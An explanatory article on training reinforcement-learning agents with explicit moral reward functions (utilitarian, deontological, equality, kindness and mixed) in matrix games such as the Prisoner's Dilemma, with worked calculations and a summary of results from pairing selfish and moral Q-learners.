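# Teaching Reinforcement-Learning Agents to Cooperate with Explicit Moral Reward Functions

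## Social dilemmas, reinforcement learning and the idea of a moral reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. When several agents share an environment, one agent's reward can depend on what the others do, so an agent trained only on its own reward may learn to raise it at the others' expense. Some researchers try to prevent this by changing the reward. They express a moral principle, such as "maximise the joint payoff" or "do not betray a partner who cooperated", as a formula and use it to compute a number after each move. They then train the agent on that number, either in place of its original reward or in addition to it.

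Most of the experiments use small games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. A few numbers are enough to describe the whole conflict between private and common interest in such a game, and it is easy to see whether an agent has learned to cooperate.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. The matrix lists each player's payoff, with the row player's first.

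| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses these payoffs for the game, and Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained language models on the same matrix in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). The exact numbers matter less than their order. The dilemma is the same in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), where the payoff is 1 for the lone cooperator and 2 for mutual defection.

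In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, defecting scores 4 and cooperating scores 3. If the other defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Both players can reason this way, so both defect and each scores 1, when each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector exploits the cooperator.

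Repeating the game changes the problem because each player can respond to the other's previous move. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play the game a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, distinguished games with a known number of rounds from games in which another round is always possible. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. This argument does not apply when there is no known last round.

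The best-known strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player faces tit-for-tat and discounts payoffs by a tenth each round. Always cooperating is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which sums to 30. Always defecting earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 13. Alternating between the two moves gives about 21. So even a player with no concern for the other does best by cooperating, as long as each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before (the threshold for this payoff matrix).

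This makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. The best reply to an opponent who always defects is still to defect every time, and once two players are both defecting, neither has a selfish reason to stop alone.

### Greed, fear and the other games

Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions. Each player must prefer mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to being the lone cooperator. Steady cooperation must also yield more than taking turns at exploiting each other, which holds for the payoffs above because 3 + 3 is more than 4 + 0. Finally, players must have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed or fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines both as differences between payoffs. Greed is the lone defector's payoff minus the payoff for mutual cooperation. Fear is the payoff for mutual defection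 minus the lone cooperator's payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both differences are positive. For the other two classic games, *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule that greed without fear gives Chicken and fear without greed gives the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs Leibo and colleagues chose, the three games compare as follows.

| Game | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
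|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Each gets 4 for the stag and at most 3 for a hare, so a hunter gains nothing by deserting a partner who is sure to help. The only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate. An agent that keeps defecting against a reliable cooperator lowers its own reward as well as its partner's, so selfishness cannot explain its behavior, although it could in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

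In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Each would like to be the only one who defects, but a player who expects the other to defect should give way and take 1 instead of 0. Tennant and colleagues use a game of this type, called the Volunteer's Dilemma, in their 2023 experiments. Somebody has to do a chore, and each player would prefer that the other did it. If both volunteer, each gets 4. If only one volunteers, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. If neither volunteers, each gets 1.

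The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Each player starts with an endowment and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot, which is multiplied and split equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the multiplier is 2. If all contribute, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and everyone receives 20. If all keep their points, everyone has 10. But if only one player holds back, that player ends up with 25, the 10 they kept plus a quarter of 60. Each contribution of 10 returns only 5 to the person who made it. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is above 1, so that the group gains from a contribution, and below the number of players, so that the contributor loses. With the same multiplier, the dilemma gets worse as the group grows. In a group of twenty, a contributor gets back only 1 point out of 10.

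### How an agent learns to play

Many of the simpler experiments use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after every move. In the 2023 experiments of Tennant and colleagues, the state the agent observes is only the last pair of moves, its own and its opponent's. There are four possible states: both cooperated, both defected, only the agent defected, or only the opponent defected. With two actions available in each state, the agent learns eight numbers, called Q-values. Each is an estimate of the total reward from taking one action in one state and then always choosing the action with the highest Q-value, with later rewards counting for less.

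The correction has this form:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state, while max Q(s′) is the higher of the two entries for s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose both players cooperated last time, and the agent now defects while its opponent cooperates again. The agent's reward is 4. Suppose also that the table's entry for defecting after mutual cooperation is 10, and that the higher entry for the new state, in which only the agent defected, is 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new estimate is 4 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, which is 4.8 more than the current entry. With a learning rate of 0.01, the entry rises by 0.048, to 10.048. Tennant and colleagues used this discount factor and learning rate, started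 all entries at zero and let each pair of agents play 10,000 rounds.

The discounted term accounts for retaliation. If the opponent tends to punish defection, the learned values for the state after a defection fall, and part of that drop carries over to the value of defecting. With a discount factor of zero, the agent would treat every round as a game played once.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry could get stuck on the first one that looked good. So agents explore, meaning that with some probability they choose an action at random. Tennant and colleagues lowered this probability steadily from 1 to 0 over the run, so their agents started out playing entirely at random and ended up following the table.

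All of this is fairly easy against a fixed opponent like tit-for-tat, whose reply to a given state never changes. It gets harder when the opponent is learning too. In the Stag Hunt, for example, if the partner cooperates half the time, hunting stag and hunting hare both give an average reward of 2 per round. Cooperation is better if the partner cooperates more often than that, and defection is better if it cooperates less often. But the partner keeps changing how it plays in response to the first agent, so the estimates in the table are partly out of date. Such an environment is called non-stationary, and *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys attempts to cope with it. Leibo and colleagues accept the problem. Each of their agents treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about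 how it learns, which Leibo and colleagues regard as a form of bounded rationality.

The instability helps cooperation less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed and fear both equal 1 in the matrix above, so defecting yields a reward exactly 1 higher than cooperating in the current round, however often the opponent cooperates. Defection earns 2.5 on average and cooperation 1.5 while both agents play at random, and these figures approach 1 and 0 once both mostly defect. The agents' estimates therefore go out of date, but defection keeps its immediate advantage, which only the prospect of future rounds can outweigh.

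### Changing what counts as reward

The update rule does not specify where the reward comes from. Tennant and colleagues distinguish the game (or extrinsic) reward, which is the payoff in the matrix, from the moral (or intrinsic) reward, which the agent computes from a written principle. The moral reward may use the payoffs or ignore them.

Changing the reward affects what an agent learns from its first moves. Suppose its table starts at zero, both players have just cooperated, and the opponent keeps cooperating. The agent tries cooperation once and then defection once. With the game reward, the entry for cooperation becomes 0.03 and the entry for defection 0.04, so defection is ahead. If the reward is instead the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperation brings 6 and defection 4, so the entries become 0.06 and 0.04 and cooperation is ahead. The game, the opponent and the learning rule are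 the same in both cases. Researchers can still record the game payoffs when the agent isn't trained on them, and so measure how much payoff it gives up by acting morally.

The principles come from three traditions in moral philosophy:

- **Utilitarianism**, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, judges an action by its consequences and calls it right if it produces the greatest total welfare for everyone affected. In a game, the players' payoffs stand in for welfare.
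- **Deontology**, which these papers trace to Immanuel Kant, judges an action by whether it conforms to a duty or norm, even if breaking the norm would bring better results. The norm in most of the experiments is conditional cooperation: do not defect against someone who has just cooperated.
- **Virtue ethics**, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from traits of character such as fairness or kindness and asks that people act in accordance with them. A person can have several virtues and give them different weights.

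Tennant and colleagues call their agents very simplified versions of these systems, which seems right, since a penalty for one kind of move captures little of Kant's theory of duty. Virtue ethics has proved the hardest of the three to write down. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) sorted the literature by ethical theory and could place only four papers under virtue ethics, compared with about a dozen each under deontology and consequentialism.

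### Why write the reward down

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, commonly acquire their values through reinforcement learning from human feedback instead. People rank alternative answers from a model, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Nobody has to state which values the rankings express. A rater may prefer one answer because it is kinder, more honest or just shorter, but the data contain only the preference, not the reason for it.

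Tennant and colleagues object to training models on human comparisons in their 2024 paper. Collecting the comparisons is expensive, the raters may not represent the people whom the model will affect, and human preferences are inconsistent. Their main worry is that nobody may know what values a model has learned until it is in use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that preferences change, some are anti-social, and there is no obvious way to combine those of many people. Anyone can read and dispute the formula for a written reward, but the formula does not necessarily show what the trained agent has learned, because several quite different habits may earn the same reward.

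*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) takes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen the distinction between top-down methods, which start from a stated moral theory, and bottom-up methods, which infer values from behaviour or feedback. Top-down methods assume that people can state ethical principles explicitly, that programmers can express them in code, and that following them amounts to acting ethically. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) credits the top-down approach with transparency, while *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) notes that explicit rules often work poorly in complex situations where context matters. Moral rewards fall between the two approaches, because the designer supplies the principle but the agent must learn from experience what it requires.

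The drawback is that somebody must specify the reward for each environment. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a situation with definable choices and payoffs, whereas human feedback can cover any subject that people can write about. Specifying the reward is easy in a matrix game, because one of the two actions is defined as defection. Leibo and colleagues also built a game called Gathering, in which two players move around a grid collecting apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival. None of its eight actions is "cooperate" or "defect", so the researchers had to classify behaviour by counting how often each player fired and choosing thresholds for aggression. Anyone who wanted to penalise betrayal in Gathering would first have to decide how much firing counts as betrayal.

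## Turning a moral principle into a reward formula

Tennant and colleagues wrote five moral rewards for their 2023 experiments with matrix games. Two use only the payoffs from the current move, two use only the players' actions, and the fifth combines one of each type. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) finds the same division in the wider literature, where a moral reward either applies a function to the players' payoffs or depends on the actions they have taken.

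### The five formulas

In the table below, M is the agent's own payoff on the current move and O is the other player's. The designer chooses a positive constant ξ (xi) and a weight β between 0 and 1.

| Reward | Formula for one move | What the agent must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | M + O | Both payoffs |
| Deontological | −ξ if the agent defects and the other player cooperated on the previous move; otherwise 0 | Its own move and the other player's previous move |
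| Equality | 1 − (gap between M and O) / (M + O) | Both payoffs |
| Kindness | ξ if the agent cooperates; otherwise 0 | Its own move |
| Mixed | β × equality reward, plus (1 − β) × rescaled ξ if the agent cooperates | Its own move and both payoffs |

The equality reward is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. For two people, the ordinary coefficient is the gap between their incomes divided by twice their sum, so it never exceeds one half. Tennant and colleagues use a variant twice as large and subtract it from 1. As long as no payoff is negative, the reward runs from 0, when one player takes everything, to 1, when both get the same.

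The deontological reward is −ξ when the agent defects against a player who cooperated last time, and zero otherwise. The kindness reward gives the agent ξ every time it cooperates, no matter whom it is facing. Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5 to provide a strong signal, about as large as the biggest payoff in any of their three games.

A bonus of 5 would far outweigh an equality reward that cannot exceed 1, so the mixed reward rescales the bonus to between 0 and 1 as well. In the main results, equality and kindness each have a weight of one half.

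The next table applies the formulas to the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix given earlier, with ξ = 5, a rescaled bonus of 1 and β = 0.5. The deontological reward needs two columns because it depends on the other player's previous move.

| Outcome | Game reward | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed | Deontological, after cooperation | Deontological, after defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
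| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the agent defects | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |

With the utilitarian reward, cooperation always earns 2 more than defection: 6 rather than 4 if the other player cooperates, and 4 rather than 2 if the other player defects. By cooperating, the agent gives up 1 point of its own and adds 3 to the other player's payoff. The game reward includes only the lost point, while the utilitarian reward includes both effects. A utilitarian agent therefore earns more utilitarian reward by letting a defector exploit it than by defecting in return.

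Under the equality reward, the agent does best by matching the other player's move. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the agent's expected reward is p for cooperating and 1 − p for defecting, so it should cooperate only if the other player does so more than half the time. Once both are defecting, each gets the maximum reward of 1 and has no reason to change. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to egalitarian theories, that equality alone gives no reason to prefer a world where everyone is well off to one where everyone is equally badly off.

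Adding kindness removes much of this difficulty. With equal weights on equality and kindness, an agent facing a cooperator scores 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and an agent facing a defector scores 0.5 either way, so it never loses by cooperating. If β, the weight on equality, rises above one half, defecting against a defector scores β, more than the 1 − β from cooperating. At β = 0.9, cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates more than about 44% of the time.

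In this game, a reward for kindness alone ranks the two moves in the same order as the utilitarian reward, although the margin is 5 instead of 2. Two perfectly trained agents, one with each reward, would both cooperate on every move, so an observer could not tell them apart by their play.

The deontological reward permits several policies. In a Q-table that starts at zero, the entry for cooperating stays at zero in every state, because cooperating earns zero reward and the agent can always keep cooperating afterwards. If the other player has just defected, the entry for defecting stays at zero for the same reason. The two entries are then tied, so the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. With four states and two possible moves in each, there are sixteen fixed policies. Four of them never break the rule, including tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. A persistent defector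 can exploit an unconditional cooperator on every move, but tit-for-tat only once.

The size of the penalty makes no difference when the penalty is the agent's only reward. Doubling ξ doubles every entry in the table and leaves their order unchanged. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used the same formula with the payoffs above and found that smaller values of ξ did not affect the overall results.

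### How large a penalty must be

The size of the penalty does matter if the agent also receives its game payoff. Tennant and colleagues tried such a combined reward in their 2024 work on language models. The agent received its game payoff, minus 3 if it defected against a player who had cooperated on the previous move.

Because greed and fear both equal 1 in this matrix, the agent does not need to guess the other player's current move to work out what it gains by defecting:

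gain from defecting after the other player cooperated = 1 − ξ

gain from defecting after the other player defected = 1

Any penalty above 1 makes the first gain negative. The second stays positive because the penalty does not apply to it. An agent that looks only one move ahead should therefore cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, which is tit-for-tat apart from the opening move. With a penalty of 3, cooperating after cooperation earns 2 more than defecting, the same margin as under the utilitarian reward.

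Greed and fear may differ in other matrices, but a penalty larger than both is always enough. The designer has to choose the penalty based on the size of the payoffs. If all the payoffs were 25 times as large, running from 0 to 100, defection would gain 25 per move and a penalty of 3 would have almost no effect.

Copying the opponent is the best policy only for an agent that ignores the future. Suppose the agent faces tit-for-tat, both have just defected, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent keeps copying, both players defect forever and its discounted payoffs total 10. If it cooperates instead, it gets 0 on this move and 3 on every later one, for a discounted total of 27. It incurs no moral penalty in either case, so a far-sighted agent would cooperate for the higher payoff alone.

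The penalty also does not always match the exploitation it is meant to prevent. Whether a defection exploits the other player depends on that player's current move, but the penalty depends on their previous one. Suppose a player who defected last time now cooperates to restore good relations. The agent can defect and receive 4 without a penalty. Conversely, if a player who cooperated last time now defects, an agent that also defects is penalized although it has exploited nobody. Some mismatch is unavoidable in a simultaneous game because the agent has to choose before it sees the other player's current move. A designer could compute the penalty afterwards from both current moves, but that would be a different norm.

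### Where the payoff formulas break down

The equality formula divides by the sum of the payoffs, so it is undefined when both payoffs are zero. The matrices in the 2023 experiments avoid this because their lowest payoff is 1. But the version of Chicken that Tennant and colleagues later used to test language models gives both players 0 for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gives them 2 each, and when only one player defects, the payoffs are 1 and 4. A programmer who wanted to train an equality agent on this game would have to add a special case for mutual defection, and the formula doesn't determine what its value should be. Setting it to 1, because the payoffs are equal, makes the worst outcome in the game score as well as mutual cooperation. Setting it to 0 makes mutual defection score worse than exploitation, which earns 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

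The problem would be much more common in a game like Gathering, where players collect no apples on many moves. Inequity aversion and social value orientation, two rewards designed for such games, compare running totals instead of payoffs from a single move.

A second fault appears when a designer adds the same amount to every payoff. This doesn't change the strategy of the game, because each player still gains or loses the same amount by changing moves. Every sum in the utilitarian reward rises equally, so cooperation still leads by 2. But the equality reward for exploitation changes, as the table below shows, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection score 1 in every row.

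| Added to every payoff | Payoffs of exploiter and victim | Equality reward for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 and 10 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 2 and −2 | undefined |
| −4 | 0 and −4 | 2 |

With 10 points added, an unequal outcome reduces the agent's reward by only 0.17, instead of a full point. With 4 points subtracted, the agent earns more from exploitation than from any equal outcome, so the formula rewards inequality instead of equality. Negative payoffs are not unusual. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma story, for example, the payoffs are years in prison.

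Demir and colleagues use that story to show what happens when the shift affects only one player. The second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence they receive. If both cooperate, the first prisoner serves 1 year and the second serves 6. If the second betrays the first, the second serves 5 years and the first serves 3, so the traitor looks like the victim when their sentences are compared directly. The betrayal narrows the gap between their sentences from five years to two, so a prisoner who wanted only to reduce inequality would have a reason to betray a cooperating partner.

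Their remedy is to measure each payoff against that player's own range:

rescaled payoff = (payoff − player's lowest payoff) / (player's highest payoff − player's lowest payoff)

Both prisoners' payoffs then become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the game is symmetric again. The equality formula gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, as it did on the original matrix. Rescaling also removes the negative numbers, but it always sets each player's worst payoff to zero. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, so their payoffs there would always sum to zero and the equality formula, which divides by that sum, would be undefined. Inequity aversion, one of the two rewards that Demir and colleagues wanted to repair, avoids this problem because it subtracts payoffs without dividing by their sum.

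Rescaling also involves a moral judgement, because it treats the five extra years as irrelevant. It measures how well each player has done given what was possible for that player, which makes sense if the aim is to detect who is cooperating. But someone who thinks the prisoner with the longer sentences has a claim to better treatment would want those years to count.

Adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change which action maximises the utilitarian sum, but rescaling them can. In the original game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose one player's payoffs are multiplied by ten, perhaps because the two count in different units. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma for both, but that player now gives up 10 by cooperating and still adds only 3 to the other's payoff, so the sum falls by 7. If this player maximises the sum, it should exploit the other.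 The same is true whenever the ratio of the two scales is above 3. A formula that adds payoffs assumes that one person's gain can be compared with another's, an assumption that utilitarians and economists have long debated.

### When the other player's payoff is hidden

Three of the five rewards require the other player's payoff. In a matrix game, an agent can look this up once it has seen both moves. In other settings, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, a utilitarian agent needs either access to the other player's reward or a reliable estimate of it, whereas a deontological agent only needs to remember the other player's last move. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) argues that another agent's reward is available in simulation but rarely outside it. Autonomous cars from different manufacturers, for example, have no reason to report their objectives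 to one another.

They propose that the agent estimate the missing payoff from its own experience. The agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies the same model to another agent's observations and actions, and uses the result as that agent's payoff. In effect, it calculates what it would have earned in the other's place. In two of their three test environments, the best agents trained with these estimates matched agents that had access to the true rewards. In the third, the true rewards led to the highest total.

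If both agents have the same reward function, the estimate approximates the other's real payoff. If their reward functions differ, the agent making the estimate is judging the other's situation by its own preferences. The two payoffs are then comparable only because that agent measures both on its own scale.

Estimates of this kind are averages, so they work better in a sum than in a ratio. If the agent earns 2, and the other player earns either 4 or 0 with equal probability in situations that look the same to the agent, the model will predict 2 for the other player. The estimated utilitarian reward is 4, which is correct on average. But the estimated equality reward is 1, while the true value is 0.67 half the time and 0 the other half. Mohamed and colleagues make the same point about inequity aversion.

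### Whether the formulas fit the theories

The utilitarian formula is the closest to its source. Someone who accepts that payoffs measure welfare and that they are comparable can hardly object to adding them up. The formula even has the theory's best-known weakness, which is that it ignores who gets what: exploitation scores 4 whichever player is the victim. It also does not simply mean "cooperate". In the version of Chicken described above, mutual cooperation gives a total of 4 and a lone defection gives 5, so a utilitarian agent facing a cooperator should defect. (Taking turns at defecting beats steady cooperation in that matrix, so it fails one of the conditions that Leibo and his co-authors set for a social dilemma.)

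The deontological formula is harder to defend. For Kant, a duty does not lapse because someone else has neglected theirs, but under this formula the agent may defect without penalty after a single defection by the other player. Tennant and colleagues take the norm of conditional cooperation from the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, although their later work on populations also cites Kant. In their paper on language models, they describe the norm as an essential part of reciprocity, a mechanism that may explain how cooperation evolved in human and animal societies. Reciprocity seems to describe the penalty better than Kantian duty does.

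Kant's test was whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. If everyone follows the penalty's rule and starts by cooperating, nobody is ever free to defect, so the conditional rule produces the same behaviour as an unconditional one. Tennant and colleagues mention such a society as an extreme case for future study, and they credit Kant among others with the idea. But two players who both follow the rule and start by defecting can keep defecting forever without breaking it. The kindness reward avoids this problem because it rewards cooperation whatever the other player has done. It is arguably more Kantian than the penalty, although Tennant and colleagues class it as a virtue. A utility function from economics called *homo moralis* comes closer still to Kant's test, because it gives weight to the payoff a player would receive if everyone made the same move.

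When the designer adds a penalty to the game reward, a large enough payoff can outweigh it. With a penalty of 3, an agent facing a reliable cooperator should betray it once the payoff for doing so exceeds 6. No such threshold exists when the penalty is the only reward, so that version is closer to the idea of a duty. Even then, the agent learns to minimise the discounted total of its own betrayals. If one betrayal now would prevent two soon afterwards, it should betray now, whereas a Kantian would presumably refuse. This conflict cannot arise in the games discussed here, because the agent can always keep the rule by cooperating, but it could arise where every available action breaks some rule.

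In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson instead express deontological principles in quantified modal logic, a formal language for statements about what is possible or necessary. An action either meets or fails a principle written this way, so designers don't have to decide how large the penalty for a violation should be. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson also want designers to avoid deriving what people ought to do from what people do. The deontological reward is also open to this criticism, because it takes a further argument to get from the finding that people commonly cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors to a duty to do so.

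The objection to the virtue rewards is that a bonus for single moves is a poor measure of character. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) describes virtues as dispositions of the agent's whole policy, meaning fairly stable habits that last when incentives, partners or circumstances change. The kindness formula gives the agent 5 points for one of two actions, so the agent earns as much for giving in to an exploiter as for helping a friend. It can even earn the bonus for causing harm if the actions are labelled differently. Tennant and colleagues' tests of language models include a coordination game in which mutual "defection" gives each player 4, mutual "cooperation" gives each 1, and a mismatch gives both nothing. If the partner defects in this game, a kindness agent earns its bonus by cooperating, and the partner gets nothing instead of 4.

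I say "bonus" because the formula contains nothing else, but a defender could reply that virtues begin this way. Aristotle thought that people become just by repeatedly doing just acts, and rewarding each act is a reasonable way to form a habit. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest testing whether the habit outlasts the reward by changing the agent's partner or reversing its incentives. They also criticise composite rewards, because different moral theories share no common scale and the result depends on how the designer scales each part. In the mixed reward, for example, kindness would contribute up to 2.5 points without rescaling, and equality at most 0.5. They leave open whether their own proposals can avoid reducing ethics to a single number, and suggest that if they cannot, the limitation may belong to reinforcement learning in general.

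Tennant and colleagues call their rewards "simplified yet representative" of the main ethical frameworks and present them as a starting point for agents with more complex ways of making decisions. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists transparency and low cost as strengths of predefined moral rewards, and simplicity and lack of flexibility as weaknesses.

The formulas are representative in one respect, since they separate judging by results from judging by rules by using payoffs for some and moves for others. They lose the difference between a norm that society imposes and a virtue that belongs to the agent. Tennant and colleagues label the deontological norm external and kindness internal, but in both cases the designer attaches a number to a move, and neither formula includes the norm's source. A result about "deontological" agents is therefore best read as a result about agents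 penalized for betraying recent cooperators, and it would be risky to treat it as evidence about Kantian ethics.

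## Training pairs of simple learners and seeing who gets exploited

In their 2023 experiments, Tennant and colleagues gave each of the five moral rewards to a separate Q-learning agent and added a selfish agent, which received only its own game payoff. These six types made 21 pairings, including each type against itself, and every pairing played three games. Both agents learned at the same time over 10,000 moves, and each pairing had 100 runs with different random seeds and starting states. The discount factor was 0.9, the moral bonus or penalty was 5, and the exploration rate fell steadily from 1 to 0.

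The payoffs differ from those in most of the earlier examples.

| Game | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The main results are the moves each pair made at the end of the run, when exploration had stopped, given as percentages of the 100 runs. A percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between pairings mean little.

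### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents never defected against anyone. When they met one another, they cooperated in all 100 runs. A selfish agent exploited them in all 100 runs, earning 4 per move while its partner earned 1. Two selfish agents always defected and earned 2 each.

The utilitarian and kindness agents both worked as designed. Each earns more of its own reward by cooperating with a defector than by defecting in return. The utilitarian agent earns 5 rather than 4, and the kindness agent earns 5 rather than 0.

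Retaliation could still have increased the utilitarian agent's total reward in the long run. Suppose one punishing move made the selfish agent cooperate forever. That move would lower the joint payoff by 1 once, and the cooperation would then raise it by 1 on every later move, a gain that totals 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. But a selfish Q-learner changes its behavior over hundreds of moves, and the utilitarian agent has no model of how its partner learns, so it is unlikely to discover such a plan.

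The deontological agent's result is harder to explain. Its reward is zero for either move once the opponent has defected, so it has no reason to keep cooperating with a selfish agent. When Tennant and colleagues paired it with a fixed program that always defects, it defected in about half the runs, as expected of an indifferent agent. The reward formula implies the same indifference towards a selfish learner, yet the agent cooperated every time. Something other than the reward must explain the difference, perhaps the way the program broke ties. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence that a penalty for betrayal leaves an agent defenceless, since tit-for-tat would also have avoided the penalty.

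The mixed agent behaved just like the kindness agent, although equality made up half of its reward. The reason is that kindness has the larger effect on its choice. For an agent facing a defector, the equality reward is 0.4 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With a weight of β on equality, the two moves earn:

cooperating against a defector = 0.4β + (1 − β) = 1 − 0.6β

defecting against a defector = β

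At equal weights, cooperating earns 0.7 and defecting earns 0.5. Defecting earns more only when β exceeds 0.625. Tennant and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 1 against a selfish opponent and found that the agent avoided exploitation only above 0.8, where it behaved much like a pure equality agent. The observed threshold is probably higher than the calculated one because the selfish opponent starts by playing at random. Against random play, the equality part of the reward is the same for both moves, so the kindness part makes cooperation the better-rewarded move early in training.

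### Why equality agents exploited cooperators

The equality agent was the only moral agent that defended itself against a selfish one. Both defected in every run, which gave the equality agent its maximum reward of 1. Two equality agents defected against each other in half the runs. More surprisingly, equality agents exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20% of runs, although this earned them 0.4 and cooperation would have earned them 1.

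To find out why, Tennant and colleagues looked at the equality agent's last 20 moves in each run against a utilitarian agent. It defected on every move in 9% of the runs and alternated between cooperating and defecting in 11%. Its Q-values had not settled in some of the runs. When they extended training to 50,000 moves, it cooperated with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents in every run.

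Equality agents learned slowly because of their reward. An equality agent does best by matching its opponent's move, but every opponent plays at random at the start, so neither move is better. One move becomes better only as the opponent explores less, and by then the agent is exploring less too. A selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can learn from the extra 1 per move it gets by defecting throughout the run.

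More training is unlikely to help two equality agents that have settled into mutual defection, which already earns them the maximum.

### The Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

In the table below, "cooperative agents" means the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents.

| Pairing and outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents: both cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
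| Selfish and cooperative: selfish agent exploits | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Selfish and cooperative: both cooperate | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
| Two selfish agents: both defect | 100% | at most 25% | 36% |
| Selfish and equality: both cooperate | 0% | 34% | 45% |
| Two equality agents: both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Equality and cooperative: equality agent exploits | 15–20% | 56–57% | 13% |

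Against a reliable cooperator, a selfish agent earns 1 point more by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 1 point more by cooperating in the Stag Hunt. A fully trained selfish agent would therefore defect in all 100 runs of the first game and cooperate in all 100 runs of the second. This qualifies the initial impression that selfish agents become much nicer outside the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The mixed results are again likely due to the random play at the start. If the partner cooperates half the time, each move earns 3 on average in either game, so chance decides which entry in the agent's table becomes larger. Because all payoffs are positive and all entries start at zero, the entry for the move the agent makes more often also grows faster, which can preserve a lead that arose by chance.

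The tests against fixed programs support this explanation. When the partner cooperated from the first move, the selfish agent learned to exploit it in the Volunteer's Dilemma but cooperate with it in the Stag Hunt. Against a partner that always played at random, the selfish agent also played at random in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Longer training would therefore probably make selfish agents more exploitative in the Volunteer's Dilemma and less so in the Stag Hunt.

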